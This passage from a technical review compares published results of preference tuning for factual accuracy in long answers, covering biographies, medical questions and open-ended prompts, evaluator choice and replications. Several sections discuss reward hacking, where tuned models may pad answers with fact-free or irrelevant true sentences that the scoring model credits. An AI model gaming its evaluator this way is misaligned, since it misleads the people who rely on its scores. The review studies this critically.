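Some of these gains are too small to distinguish from noise. If precision varies between answers with a standard deviation of 15 points, as assumed for the original study, and the two models' answers are independent, a gain has to exceed about 3 points on 183 people, 4 points on 100 and 6 points on 44 (calculated here). Both FactTune-MC gains are below the threshold for their sample size. The gains of 5.2 and 5.6 points on popular people are also below the 6-point threshold, but that threshold is probably too strict because precision above 80% leaves less room for answers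 to vary and both models wrote about the same 44 people.

Llama-2-7B-Chat appears in three studies, so it allows the most direct comparison. Tuning it on FActScore rankings cut its biography errors by 21% in the ICLR paper, 29% in Yuan and colleagues' study and 14% in Kang and colleagues' study. These figures are compatible with one another given the size of the tests, and all are far below 47%. None of the four groups repeated the headline comparison between a specialized model and the chat model. For developers improving an existing chat model, the repetitions support the smaller figure in the original paper.

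### Famous people and obscure people

The untuned Llama-2-7B-Chat scores 82.1% on popular people and 36.8% on the 183 people of mixed fame, a gap of 45 points. The evaluators may account for part of the gap, but Min and colleagues found that switching between the two recommended evaluators changed GPT-4's score by only 13 points. Most of the gap probably comes from which people were tested. The other studies fit this explanation. Lin and colleagues report 39.1% for pretrained Llama-2 7B and Zhang and colleagues report 40.5%, and both groups took their test people from the benchmark of Min and colleagues.

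The same gain is also a smaller relative reduction in errors when precision starts lower. FactTune-FS raised precision by 8.6 points in Kang and colleagues' test, more than the 5.2 points Yuan and colleagues gained with the same chat model, but its relative reduction was only half as large. A gain of 8.6 points on the popular people would have cut errors by 48% (our calculation).

The claim counts make the point more concretely. They are averages per biography, and the changes are arithmetic.

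| Model | Correct claims | Change | Wrong claims | Change | Relative cut in wrong claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2 7B, mixed fame | 13.4 → 15.4 | +2.0 | 21.8 → 20.7 | −1.1 | 5% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, popular | 27.4 → 29.2 | +1.8 | 6.0 → 4.3 | −1.7 | 29% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, popular | 33.9 → 35.8 | +1.9 | 5.4 → 3.2 | −2.2 | 41% |

In all three cases, tuning added about two correct claims to a biography and removed one or two wrong ones. All three pass the preprint's "strict improvement" test, and the accuracy gains didn't come from making fewer claims. The difference between 5% and 41% comes mostly from the number of wrong claims before tuning, which was four times as high in the test with obscure people. The changes may be so similar partly by luck, since the starting models and the people in the training biographies were different.

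Tuning on obscure people would probably also help less, because preference tuning needs samples that differ in accuracy for a reason the model can learn. If a model knows an actor's birth year but sometimes samples a wrong one, some of its ten biographies will have the right year and the ranking will favour them. If it never learned a minor footballer's birth year, all ten biographies will contain guesses and the ranking will favour the luckier ones. Reporting the gain separately for famous and obscure people would test this explanation directly, but none of the four groups does so.

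The cuts of 6% and 14% are therefore more relevant to what tuning would do for requests about little-known people than the cuts of 29% and 41%, which are best treated as results for celebrities.

### Evaluators and the number of pairs

The two studies that share the 183 test people used different evaluators. Lin and colleagues used a Llama model with the added statistical check, and Kang and colleagues used ChatGPT without it. The check can only change a claim's label from supported to unsupported, so it makes the first evaluator stricter than it would be otherwise. That may have lowered the scores before and after tuning, but it is unclear which evaluator would show the larger gain. The starting models also differ, so the gap between 6% and 14% can't be attributed to the evaluator.

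The number of preference pairs doesn't explain the ranking of the results. The largest error reductions came from fewer than 2,800 pairs, and the 6% reduction came from a set that may have been eight times as large. Yuan and colleagues varied the number of pairs for Llama-2-7B-Chat and found that the biography score soon leveled off. Pairs with a wide margin in FActScore weren't reliably better than pairs with a narrower one.

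The number of different people in the training set might matter more. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their weak FactTune-MC results may come from having few training prompts, which covered 50 people, compared with the 288 that Tian and colleagues set aside for training. But a small number of people doesn't always prevent a gain. Self-Eval-SKT gained 6 to 8 points in Zhang and colleagues' study with the same 50 people. If Yuan and colleagues sampled ten biographies per person, as the original study did, their 2,730 pairs could have come from as few as 61 people, at up to 45 pairs per person.

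Sampling settings may also play a part. Tian and colleagues sampled at temperature 1.0, while Lin and colleagues used 0.7 and excluded the least likely words. Lower temperatures make the ten biographies of a person more alike, which leaves smaller differences to rank. None of these studies tested this effect in isolation.

Yuan and colleagues also tried more specific pairs. They extracted single claims from the biographies and repeatedly asked the model whether each was true. When it gave both right and wrong verdicts on a claim, they paired one of each. Adding 2,063 such pairs to the ordinary ones raised Llama-2's precision on biographies by 0.4 to 2.5 points with every training loss they tried, but lowered Llama-3's by 1 to 2 points with four of the five (my arithmetic). These changes are small for a test on biographies of 44 people, and they don't show that finer-grained pairs help on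 the task the model was trained for.

### The choice of training loss

Yuan and colleagues trained on the same pairs with DPO and four alternatives. RSO replaces DPO's smooth loss with a hinge loss, which stops adjusting the model once it favors the preferred answer by a set margin. IPO aims for a fixed gap between the two answers to avoid overfitting. CPO approximates the DPO loss using less memory. KTO rewards good answers directly and doesn't model which of two answers is preferred. The changes in error rate below are arithmetic.

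| Training loss | Llama-2 precision | Change in error rate | Llama-3 precision | Change in error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (untuned) | 82.11% | n/a | 86.37% | n/a |
| DPO | 87.35% | −29% | 91.94% | −41% |
| CPO | 89.15% | −39% | 91.25% | −36% |
| RSO | 87.63% | −31% | 89.82% | −25% |
| IPO | 85.66% | −20% | 82.81% | +26% |
| KTO | 82.88% | −4% | 86.17% | +1% |

Two of the five losses gave Llama-3 no gain, and IPO made it clearly worse. With the same preference pairs, model and test people, results ranged from a 41% cut in errors to a 26% increase, a wider spread than the one between groups in the main table. IPO and KTO may have done badly because of their settings, since Yuan and colleagues describe one learning rate and one number of passes over the data for all five losses. Either way, a developer who swaps DPO for another loss shouldn't assume that the published reductions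 still apply.

The table these scores come from probably contains at least one copying error. For a variant of IPO training that adds trivia questions, it lists the same biography precision, correct claims and wrong claims for Llama-2 and Llama-3 (85.55, 28.77 and 4.77). That row isn't used here, but the likely error is a reason not to rely on any single entry.

### Rankings based on the model's confidence

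The largest disagreement with the original study is over FactTune-MC. On biographies, Tian and colleagues' scores work out to 40% fewer errors than the SFT model for Llama-1 and 31% fewer for Llama-2. Zhang and colleagues found reductions of 0.3% and 4% for the same two model families, but they compared against the pretrained model with five examples in the prompt and no SFT step. The people in their test set also seem to have been more obscure, since starting precision was 31% to 41%, against about 70% in the original study.

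Obscure people should be especially hard for FactTune-MC, because resampling provides little useful information when the model makes a different guess each time.

Zhang and colleagues' own method shows the model a question and a proposed answer, offers the options "True" and "False", and uses the probability of "True" as the claim's score. With no further training, this cut biography errors by only 1% for Llama-7B and 4% for Llama-2-7B (calculated), about the same as FactTune-MC. The gains of 10% to 11% came after they trained the model to judge answers. They sampled answers to about 82,000 prompts from Wikipedia and a collection of multiple-choice tests, labelled each answer by comparing it with a reference answer, and trained the model on some 2.5 million true-or-false examples.

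Zhang and colleagues describe the approach as needing no external knowledge. That is true of the biographies, but the training that made the approach work used reference answers to supply judgment the plain model lacked. The result still suggests that better rankings can raise the gain even with only 50 people in the training set.

Precision can improve even when biographies contain more wrong claims. Tuning Llama-2-7B with Self-Eval-SKT raised the number of wrong claims per biography from 12.7 to 14.4 and correct claims from 8.8 to 12.1. With FactTune-MC, wrong claims rose by a calculated 28%. In both cases, the biographies became longer, and precision improved because correct claims grew proportionally faster than wrong ones. On the older Llama-7B, Self-Eval-SKT reduced wrong claims from 16.9 to 13.5 and slightly increased correct ones.

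### Preferred answers written with a search tool

In their pilot, Lin and colleagues tried to get better training pairs by letting the model look things up, which led to the drop to 23.5% described earlier. With retrieved Wikipedia passages in its prompt, the pretrained model wrote biographies that were 55.4% accurate. These served as training examples for the SFT model and then as the preferred answers in DPO. The final model wrote longer, more detailed biographies than the SFT model, but nearly all the added detail was false. Correct claims per biography fell from 13.5 to 12.7, while wrong claims rose from 23.7 to 34.9.

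Kang and colleagues found the opposite on the same 183 people. They compared several kinds of preferred answer for tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat, with 20 of the model's ordinary biographies of each person as the rejected answers. One kind came from plain retrieval. The others came from their method, EVER, in which the model writes one sentence at a time, turns each factual detail into a yes-or-no question, checks it, and corrects the sentence before going on. The check can use the model's own knowledge or evidence from Google Search. The last column is calculated from the reported figures.

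| Source of preferred answers | Precision of the method itself | Precision of the tuned model | Share of the gain kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untuned chat model, for comparison | 36.8% | n/a | n/a |
| Best of the model's own samples by FActScore (FactTune-FS) | n/a | 45.4% | n/a |
| EVER, checking against the model's own knowledge | 46.7% | 47.3% | all |
| Plain retrieval | 79.4% | 50.2% | 31% |
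| EVER, checking against search results | 76.9% | 52.8% | 40% |
| EVER, with retrieval before writing and search checks after | 86.4% | 53.9% | 34% |

The best of these tuned models cut the error rate by 27%, about twice the reduction from FactTune-FS. But the tuned models kept only about a third of the accuracy that search provided. When the preferred answers relied only on what the model already knew, the tuned model fully matched their accuracy. This fits the idea that preference tuning mostly draws out knowledge a model already has, and that facts from a search tool don't transfer well through a few thousand examples about other people.

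Retrieval-written answers helped one model and harmed the other, and several differences between the set-ups could explain why. Lin and colleagues started from a pretrained model they had already fine-tuned on retrieval-written biographies, a step that had lowered its precision. Kang and colleagues started from a chat model and had much more accurate answers to train on (79.4% against 55.4%).

Length may be part of the explanation too. In Lin and colleagues' tests, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-2-Chat wrote more than twice as many claims per biography as the pretrained model of that size. If the 7-billion-parameter chat model is similar, training it to prefer answers based on a few retrieved passages could have taught it to write less and so make fewer unsupported claims. The pretrained 7-billion-parameter model didn't have this excess, since its biographies were about as long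 with retrieval as without. Kang and colleagues don't give claim counts for the tuned models, so this is a guess. Lin and colleagues' warning about unfamiliar facts is plausible, but these results don't support it as a general rule.

### Medical questions

The ICLR paper reported 50% fewer medical errors than Llama-2-Chat, and a 13% reduction when the chat model itself was tuned. None of the four biography studies tested long medical answers, so neither figure has been checked in the same units. The nearest comparison, by Jeong and colleagues, measures something else.

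They built a test from five existing sets of patient questions, such as "what could be causing the white tongue?" For every question there is a list of statements that a good answer must contain and a list of statements that would be nice to have. Doctors wrote the answers for some of the sets, and GPT-4 generated the rest, along with most of the statements. A small classifier, BioBERT, decides whether a model's answer includes or contradicts each statement. Their factuality score combines the two:

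$$\text{score} = 100 \times \left( \frac{\text{must-have statements included}}{\text{all must-have statements}} - \frac{\text{statements contradicted}}{\text{all statements}} \right)$$

Suppose a question has three must-have and two nice-to-have statements, and an answer includes two of the must-haves and contradicts one of the five statements. It scores 67 − 20 = 47. An empty answer scores 0, so a negative score means the percentage of all statements the answer contradicted was higher than the percentage of must-haves it included. The score depends on completeness, which factual precision doesn't measure. It also leaves out false claims on subjects outside the lists, which factual precision would count. A model could therefore improve greatly on one measure and not at all on the other.

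The training resembles FactTune but runs in rounds. Jeong and colleagues first fine-tune the model on its own best answers with supervised learning. The model then writes six answers to each question, one by always choosing the most likely word and five by sampling. They score the answers on factuality, word overlap with the reference answer and similarity of meaning, split them into preferred and rejected at a threshold, and run DPO. The tuned model writes the answers for the next round. They train on all but one set of questions and test on the one left out.

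After one step, the factuality score rose for all five models on all five question sets. The table shows three of the models, with the score after the step calculated from the reported gain.

| Question set | Llama-2 | Mistral | BioMistral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LiveQA | 16.1 → 42.3 | 19.1 → 33.6 | −45.3 → 38.1 |
| MedicationQA | −2.4 → 14.1 | 13.1 → 35.0 | −74.2 → 41.8 |
| HealthSearchQA | 24.8 → 36.4 | 57.4 → 67.6 | −17.8 → 53.7 |
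| K-QA Golden | 0.8 → 38.2 | 15.8 → 50.4 | −26.0 → 51.1 |
| K-QA Silver | −18.6 → −5.2 | −14.4 → 54.9 | −45.1 → 19.5 |

BioMistral, a model trained on medical text, gains the most, and its score started far below zero. It contradicted the reference answers so often that it was probably failing to give usable answers at all, and much of its gain may come from learning to answer in the expected form. Jeong and colleagues say that the first DPO round discourages "nonsensical or repetitive" answers.

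It is also unclear how much of this first step is preference tuning. In its discussion of later results, the paper calls DPO step 2 and repeated DPO step 3, so step 1 may be the supervised stage. If so, the table does not show the effect of DPO.

For the later rounds, Jeong and colleagues plot BioMistral's scores on K-QA Golden, where doctors wrote the reference answers. The scores level off after step 2 and reach those of GPT-4 at step 3. The researchers also used FActScore to check claims against Wikipedia and a collection of medical literature. Precision fell after supervised fine-tuning, then rose well above its starting level over the DPO rounds. This is the study's best evidence that preference tuning makes long medical answers more accurate, because it separates the effect of preference tuning from that of supervised fine-tuning and uses a measure the models weren't trained on. But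 the study plots these scores without giving error counts, so they can't be compared with the 50% or 13% figures.

Some evidence helps explain why confidence-based rankings gave weak results on medical subjects in the original study. Zhang and colleagues tested how well Llama-2-7B could tell a correct answer from a wrong one, using the probability it gave to "True". The correct answer got the higher probability 80% of the time on commonsense questions but only 53% of the time on questions from the US medical licensing exam, where guessing would give 50%. After extra training in judging answers, the medical figure rose to 60%. Exam questions are harder than those patients ask, and FactTune-MC measures confidence by resampling, but a model that can barely recognize a correct medical answer is a poor source of medical preference pairs.

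## Results on open-ended questions

A biography request always calls for facts, and one Wikipedia article usually covers most of them. Requests to a general assistant are more varied. A bedtime story doesn't need to be factual, while a history of coffee can draw on a dozen articles. Several groups have trained on varied prompts like these and tested on similar ones, and they report error rate reductions of 4% to 56%. Much of that range comes from the choice of evaluator. On the same test, one tuned model showed an 8% reduction with one evaluator and a 56% reduction with another.

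### Picking out the prompts that need facts

Lin and colleagues wanted to tune a general assistant, which also gets requests where ranking responses by factual precision makes no sense, such as one for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. Their method, FLAME, therefore starts by using the SFT model to classify each prompt as fact-based or not, with the yes-or-no question "do you need the factual knowledge from Wikipedia?" Of the 3,200 prompts in their supervised fine-tuning data, 1,013 were classified as fact-based. The sorting is rough, since a request to solve a cubic equation also counted as fact-based.

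For preference training, Llama-2-Chat generated about 20,000 more prompts, and the SFT model answered each one four times. The SFT model then graded how well each of its answers followed the instruction, from 1 to 5. For fact-based prompts, a fact-checker also calculated the share of each answer's claims that Wikipedia passages supported. For each prompt, the answers with the highest and lowest instruction grades formed an instruction pair. On fact-based prompts, the answers with the highest and lowest shares of supported claims also formed a factuality pair, unless their instruction grades differed by more than 0.5. This produced 18,454 instruction pairs and 3,315 factuality pairs for the SFT model, and the combined training used both kinds equally often.

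The fact-checker's assessments of single answers agreed only weakly with human annotations. When Lin and colleagues ranked answers by number of errors using each source, the rank correlation was 0.34, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order.

### FLAME at 70 billion parameters

The tests used three sets of prompts: the 183 biography prompts from their pilot study, 241 prompts from Alpaca Eval, a general test of instruction following, selected as fact-based with the same yes-or-no question, and 141 information-seeking prompts from FAVA, a benchmark for detecting false statements. The FAVA prompts come from several sources, including a set of data-to-text tasks and two collections of human-written chat prompts. One of those collections, Open Assistant, also supplied the prompts for supervised fine-tuning, so FAVA resembles the training data more than its variety suggests.

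The table gives FActScore precision in percent for Llama-2 70B. The win rate is the share of 805 Alpaca Eval tasks on which GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model's answer to the baseline's. The baseline is the SFT model after standard DPO, which uses only instruction pairs.

| Model | Biographies | Alpaca, fact-based | FAVA | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-Chat | 33.2 | 39.3 | 47.5 | 66.2 |
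| SFT model | 44.7 | 38.6 | 54.4 | 27.1 |
| SFT model + factuality-only DPO | 47.1 | 48.2 | 57.9 | 40.8 |
| SFT model + standard DPO | 42.3 | 41.6 | 52.9 | 50.0 |
| SFT model + both kinds of pair | 44.9 | 45.0 | 56.4 | 51.7 |
| Factuality-aware SFT model | 49.5 | 41.4 | 54.2 | 29.1 |
| Factuality-aware SFT model + standard DPO | 46.3 | 43.9 | 55.0 | 50.4 |
| FLAME (factuality-aware SFT model + both kinds of pair) | 47.9 | 48.7 | 58.9 | 51.2 |

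Factuality-only DPO cut the SFT model's error rate by 16% on the Alpaca prompts and 8% on FAVA (my calculations), compared with the 4% calculated earlier for biographies. Only the Alpaca gain, 9.6 points, is clearly larger than the margin of error. With the 15-point spread assumed earlier, that margin is about 3 points for 183 biographies and 3.5 for 141 FAVA prompts, and precision probably varies more across mixed prompts than across biographies. On FAVA, the number of wrong claims fell by 38%, much more than the error rate, partly because the answers made fewer claims.

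These gains came with a loss of helpfulness. Factuality-only DPO had a win rate of 40.8%, well below that of standard DPO, which made the SFT model more helpful but less accurate on biographies and FAVA.

FLAME aims for both factuality and helpfulness. It starts from a factuality-aware SFT model, trained on the pretrained model's own answers to fact-based prompts and on human answers to the rest, and then applies DPO with preference pairs for both goals. Compared with standard DPO, it raised precision from 42.3% to 47.9% on biographies, from 41.6% to 48.7% on the Alpaca prompts and from 52.9% to 58.9% on FAVA. These figures imply relative error reductions of 10%, 12% and 13%. GPT-4 Turbo judged the two models about equally helpful, with a 51.2% win rate for FLAME.

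Some of that improvement comes from the instruction pairs. The factuality-aware SFT model already scores 46.3%, 43.9% and 55.0% after training on those pairs alone, and adding factuality pairs raises the scores by 1.6, 4.8 and 3.9 points. On biographies, the instruction pairs lowered the score and the factuality pairs recovered about half of the loss, so FLAME ends up 1.6 points below its starting model.

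Sorting prompts by whether they need facts mainly protects helpfulness. When Lin and colleagues instead built factuality pairs from every prompt, biography precision rose slightly, from 45.0% to 46.8%, but the win rate against standard DPO dropped from 51.7% to 46.8%. When they went further and checked only the sentences that contain facts, biography precision fell to 42.9%, which they attribute to errors in the sentence classifier.

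### A second attempt at FLAME

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retrained four of these models at full size. The original code and reward models aren't public, so they rebuilt the data and substituted an open fact-checker and a newer GPT-4 judge. The error-rate columns are calculated from other figures.

| FLAME against standard DPO | Gain, original | Error rate, original | Gain, retrained | Error rate, retrained |
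| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biographies | +5.6 points | −10% | +2.6 points | −5% |
| Alpaca, fact-based | +7.1 points | −12% | +2.5 points | −4% |
| FAVA | +6.0 points | −13% | −0.6 points | +1% |
| Win rate | 51.2% | n/a | 37.7% | n/a |

Two of the three factuality gains remained but were less than half as large, and the FAVA gain disappeared. The claim that improving factuality doesn't reduce helpfulness also didn't hold up. Amatya and colleagues caution that they trained each model only once and can't separate the effect of their substitutions from that of the method. Still, their result is the only outside check of FLAME at 70 billion parameters, and it suggests the original figures are at the top of a range.

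### Mask-DPO on ANAH questions

In *Mask-DPO*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report a much larger reduction. They tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model, on questions from ANAH, a dataset built for studying false statements in model answers. Each question belongs to a topic, usually the thing it asks about, as in "What is a hei-tiki?" (a Māori pendant). The training set has 8,046 questions, three on each of 2,682 topics. The 177 test questions cover none of these topics.

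The model answered every training question 32 times. ANAH-v2, a model trained to annotate answers to this kind of question, then labelled each sentence. An answer's score was the share of its sentences without a false or unverifiable statement. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed the preference pair for each question.

Ordinary DPO raises the probability of the whole preferred answer, including its false sentences, and lowers the probability of the whole rejected answer, including its true ones. Mask-DPO avoids this by leaving those sentences out of the loss.

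Gu and colleagues scored the test answers with both ANAH-v2 and FActScore. The cuts in error rate are arithmetic and relative to the untuned model.

| Model | Precision, ANAH-v2 | Cut in error rate | Precision, FActScore | Cut in error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untuned chat model | 49.2% | n/a | 19.4% | n/a |
| FactTune, rerun by Gu and colleagues | 56.8% | 15% | 22.7% | 4% |
| FLAME recipe, rerun by Gu and colleagues | 63.0% | 27% | not reported | n/a |
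| Plain DPO on ANAH-v2 labels | 68.4% | 38% | 23.4% | 5% |
| Mask-DPO | 77.5% | 56% | 25.6% | 8% |

Mask-DPO reduced errors by 56% when measured with the evaluator that also labelled its training data, and by 8% when measured with FActScore. Its FActScore also rose on biographies, a subject outside the training set.

### Why the two evaluators disagree

A simple model of an imperfect evaluator helps in weighing the two figures. Suppose it accepts a true claim with probability $a$ and a false one with probability $b$. If $p$ is the real precision, then

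$$\text{measured precision} = b + (a-b)\,p$$

If $a$ and $b$ stay the same during tuning, the measured gain is the real gain multiplied by $(a-b)$. An evaluator that often rejects true claims or accepts false ones therefore makes a real improvement look smaller. ANAH-v2 measured a gain of 28.3 points and FActScore 6.1. If the ANAH-v2 figure were right, $a-b$ for FActScore would be about 0.22 (calculated), so FActScore would barely distinguish true claims from false ones on these questions. This is possible, since FActScore was designed for biographies and rated only 19% of the untuned model's claims as supported.

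Alternatively, $b$ may have risen for ANAH-v2 through reward overoptimization, a risk that Tian and colleagues also faced with FactTune-FS. Because ANAH-v2 picked the training pairs, training could have favoured the kinds of false sentence that it accepts as true. FActScore isn't open to this problem because it wasn't used to choose Mask-DPO's pairs.

The labels also let a model raise its score by writing more sentences with no facts in them, because ANAH-v2 has a category for such sentences and Gu and colleagues count them as correct. The one pair of answers they print suggests this may be happening. The tuned model's answer about the hei-tiki opens with a line introducing "some key facts", includes a statement that the pendant's exact purpose is not well documented, and closes with a hope that this helps. The untuned answer has no such opening or sign-off. The paper doesn't report the share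 of fact-free sentences, so this one example can't show how common they are.

Gu and colleagues acknowledge that using one model for both jobs risks reward hacking, their term for overoptimization. They argue that the effect is small because FActScore moves in the same direction. That direction looks reliable, since Mask-DPO's 6.1-point gain on FActScore is about twice the noise margin for 177 questions. The ranking of the methods is less certain, because pooling the claims that FActScore counted reverses the order of FactTune and Mask-DPO (24.4% and 24.1%, calculated).

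### The FactTune rerun against plain DPO

FactTune also applies plain DPO to ranked answers, but the FactTune rerun scored 56.8% when evaluated with ANAH-v2, while the plain-DPO run scored 68.4%. According to Gu and colleagues, the runs differ mainly in how the answers were ranked. They used FActScore to build the FactTune pairs and ANAH-v2 to build the others. They conclude that the labelling model strongly affects how well factuality tuning works, and that reward hacking can't explain the gap because plain DPO leads on both evaluators.

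The lead is 11.6 points when measured with ANAH-v2 but 0.8 points with FActScore, which is too small to distinguish from noise. The FActScore result shows that ANAH-v2's labels were at least no worse than FActScore's, even when answers were scored with FActScore, but it can't confirm that they were much better. The rerun is also a poor test of what FactTune can do, because it used FActScore labels for questions FActScore wasn't designed for.

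Other experiments in the paper give clearer results because the evaluators agree. In one, Gu and colleagues gave the model a reference document when it wrote the preferred answers but not the rejected ones. The tuned model scored lower than the untuned one on both evaluators (39.4% against 49.2%, and 16.2% against 19.4%), which matches the drop that Lin and colleagues saw with biographies written using retrieval. Pairs sampled from another model, InternLM2-7B, raised the ANAH-v2 score by only 10 points, while pairs from the model's own answers raised it by 28. Tian and colleagues may have tuned Llama-2 on answers from Llama-1, and this result suggests that such a mismatch could have reduced their gain.

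Gu and colleagues also tested whether tuning changes what the model knows. They sampled up to 256 answers per question and kept the one that ANAH-v2 scored highest. With one sample, the untuned model scored 47.8% and the tuned one 70.7%; with 256, they scored 81.0% and 94.1%. Gu and colleagues take the remaining gap as evidence that tuning altered the model's internal knowledge, and not just the odds of saying what it already knew. But the gap shrank from 23 points to 13. ANAH-v2 also both chose the answers and marked them, so a tuned model that had learned to write answers ANAH-v2 scores highly could produce the same result.

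### LongFact and scores that reward length

LongFact is a set of questions that GPT-4 wrote on 38 topics, mostly in the sciences, social sciences and humanities. The questions need answers several paragraphs long. Its evaluator, SAFE, works much like FActScore but checks claims with a search engine. The usual score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of precision and a kind of recall, which is the number of supported claims divided by a target K and capped at 1. With K set to 100, an answer with 40 supported claims out of 50 has 80% precision, 40% recall and an F1 of 53%.

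The choice of K can change F1 scores substantially. *HalluLens*, a 2025 benchmark paper, reports an F1 of 95.0 for GPT-4 Turbo with K at 64 and 66.4 with K at 178.

In *FactAlign*, Huang and Chen (2024) trained on LongFact-style prompts. Their method is related to factuality preference tuning but replaces DPO with KTO, which doesn't need preference pairs. An answer counts as good if its F1@100 is above 0.75, and a second term in the loss rewards individual sentences whose claims are all supported. Training ran for three rounds, with new samples each time, and also used general preference data. The last column is calculated from the others.

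| Model | F1@100 | Precision | Cut in error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2B, after supervised fine-tuning | 61.7 → 86.5 | 77.4% → 79.6% | 10% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 66.9 → 82.3 | 74.4% → 78.3% | 15% |
| Llama-3-8B chat model | 80.0 → 87.3 | 71.9% → 78.5% | 23% |

The headline 40.1% improvement for Gemma-2B is the relative rise in F1, while the error rate fell by 10%. As Huang and Chen note, most of the F1 gain came from answers with twice as many claims.

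Their single-round ablations show how much the general preference data matters. Gemma-2B reached 78.4% precision with both kinds of data, 69.9% with only the general data, and 65.7% with only the factuality data. The last figure is far below the starting model's because the model overfitted and repeated itself. When they trained on half of the topics, F1 on the other half was 72.2, against 68.2 with general data alone, so some of the gain carried over to new topics. GPT-3.5 with Wikipedia search provided both the training labels and the LongFact scores, so the shared-evaluator problem applies here too.

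Amatya and colleagues used 190 LongFact prompts to test the Llama-3 model that Huang and Chen released. Precision rose from 67.5% to 73.0%, which works out to a 17% cut in error rate. F1@100 rose by 2.7 points, compared with 7.3 in the original paper. They used a regenerated version of LongFact, so absolute scores aren't comparable, but the precision gain is close to the published one. When they retrained Gemma-2B without the general preference data, F1 fell by 2.6 points, consistent with the ablation. Scoring one unchanged model twice on 64 prompts gave F1 scores 1.5 points apart.

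*Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) uses no outside evidence and, much like FactTune-MC, ranks the model's answers by how consistent their claims are across samples. After training on 2,097 LongFact prompts, its models scored on average 1.95 points above FactAlign across LongFact and biographies, as measured by FActScore, but scored below FactAlign in one of the four comparisons. A change of evaluator could shift the gap between two tuned models by about two points.

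### One test for several methods

To compare five factuality methods under the same conditions, Amatya and colleagues applied each to the same chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They scored the results with VeriScore, which extracts only checkable claims and compares each with ten web search results. On 248 fact-based Alpaca prompts, precision was 61.8% for the untuned model, 62.1% for FLAME and 59.8% for FactAlign. Neither method's difference from the untuned model was statistically significant.

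The third method Amatya and colleagues tested on long answers comes from *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025). It scores new answers throughout training instead of ranking a fixed set. It had the largest published gain, raising precision on fact-based Alpaca prompts from 60.2% to 79.7%, which roughly halves the error rate, from 39.8% to 20.3%. In the common test it reached 62.4%, but Amatya and colleagues could run only about a tenth of the original training steps. They trained all five methods on smaller budgets than in the original papers, adjusted only a small add-on to the model's weights, and ran each method once. The common test is therefore weak evidence that the methods can't work, but better evidence that their gains are fragile.

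These results depended more on how answers were scored than on how models were trained. VeriScore credits true claims even when they are irrelevant to the question. Chen and colleagues report that an early model, asked who Leon Wildes was, called him an immigration attorney and then listed correct facts about immigration law. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision on the Alpaca prompts by 11 to 15 points for every method that wrote long answers. One method had learned to reply in a word or two, and its precision was 10% when answers with no checkable claims were scored as zero and 78% when they were left out.

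Two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims by hand, without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. They agreed on 78% of the claims, and VeriScore matched their shared label on 84% of those. Among the claims they agreed on, the researchers judged 97% of those VeriScore accepted to be supported, but also 35% of those it rejected.

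## Transfer to subjects absent from training

The smallest change from the training data is a new person or topic with the same kind of request, and most results so far come from tests of this kind. A larger change is a different long-form task, such as medical questions for a model trained on biographies. The largest is a different form of answer, such as a single name or date. Tests on a different long-form task matter most to a developer who can build preference pairs for one subject and wants fewer errors in long answers on others.

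Researchers call test prompts in-domain when they resemble the training prompts and out-of-domain when they don't, though each group defines the boundary differently. Three studies of factuality preference tuning have tested long answers to out-of-domain prompts, and precision usually rose. In the two studies that trained on a single subject, the out-of-domain gain was roughly a third to a half of the in-domain gain.

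### Swapping biographies and medical questions

Tian and colleagues tuned Llama-2-Chat on preference pairs ranked by FActScore, using pairs from one of two subjects and testing the model on the other. The figures below come from the ICLR paper, and the reductions in error rate are calculated from them.

| Test subject | Training pairs | Precision | Cut in error rate | Correct claims | Wrong claims |
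| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biographies | None (untuned) | 77.4% | n/a | 21.41 | 6.30 |
| Biographies | Biographies | 82.1% | 21% | 20.02 | 4.38 |
| Biographies | Medical questions | 79.6% | 10% | 21.06 | 5.45 |
| Medical questions | None (untuned) | 61.9% | n/a | 9.61 | 6.69 |
| Medical questions | Medical questions | 66.7% | 13% | 11.94 | 6.21 |
| Medical questions | Biographies | 63.5% | 4% | 11.56 | 6.66 |

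Training on medical questions cut the error rate in biographies about half as much as training on biographies did. Training on biographies cut the medical error rate a third as much as training on medical questions did. With biography training, the medical error rate fell because each answer gained about two correct claims, while the number of wrong claims hardly changed.

The 4% also depends on averaging precision over answers. Pooling the claims instead gives a reduction of 11%, compared with 17% for training on medical questions (calculated here). The biography figures barely change.

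The two cross-subject gains, 2.2 points on 125 biographies and 1.6 points on 100 medical answers, are small enough to be chance. With the 15-point spread between answers assumed earlier, the margins of error are about 3.7 and 4.2 points if the two models' answers are independent. If the two models' scores on the same request have a correlation of 0.5, the margins shrink to 2.6 and 2.9 points, still larger than the gains. Tian and colleagues write that factuality tuning "generalizes across datasets", but their evidence is these two small gains.

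The cross-subject model performed about as well as some models tuned on the test subject. On biographies it scored 79.6%, while tuning on biographies ranked by the model's own confidence gave 79.5% and 78.4%. On medical questions it scored 63.5%, against 62.7% and 63.9% for the confidence-based variants. For this chat model, tuning on a different subject lowered the score about as much as ranking without reference text. The similarity reflects the small gains from confidence-based ranking more than strong transfer.

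The two tasks are also more alike than their subjects suggest. The same pipeline produced both sets of pairs, and each request asks for a short paragraph about one person or condition. A model could carry over a way of writing safe paragraphs about a named topic without becoming more careful about facts in general. The test also covers only the chat model, and there is no cross-subject result for the specialized SFT models behind the headline reductions.

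### From biographies to open-ended requests

Yuan and colleagues used test prompts further from the training data. They tuned two chat models on biographies of popular people, using five training losses, then evaluated them on 100 FAVA prompts, such as a request to explain the company Hypermarcas, including its industry and key person. The table shows the change in precision from the untuned model, in points, calculated by subtraction.

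| Training loss | Llama-2, biographies | Llama-2, FAVA | Llama-3, biographies | Llama-3, FAVA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | +5.2 | +2.0 | +5.6 | +3.2 |
| CPO | +7.0 | +1.9 | +4.9 | +2.3 |
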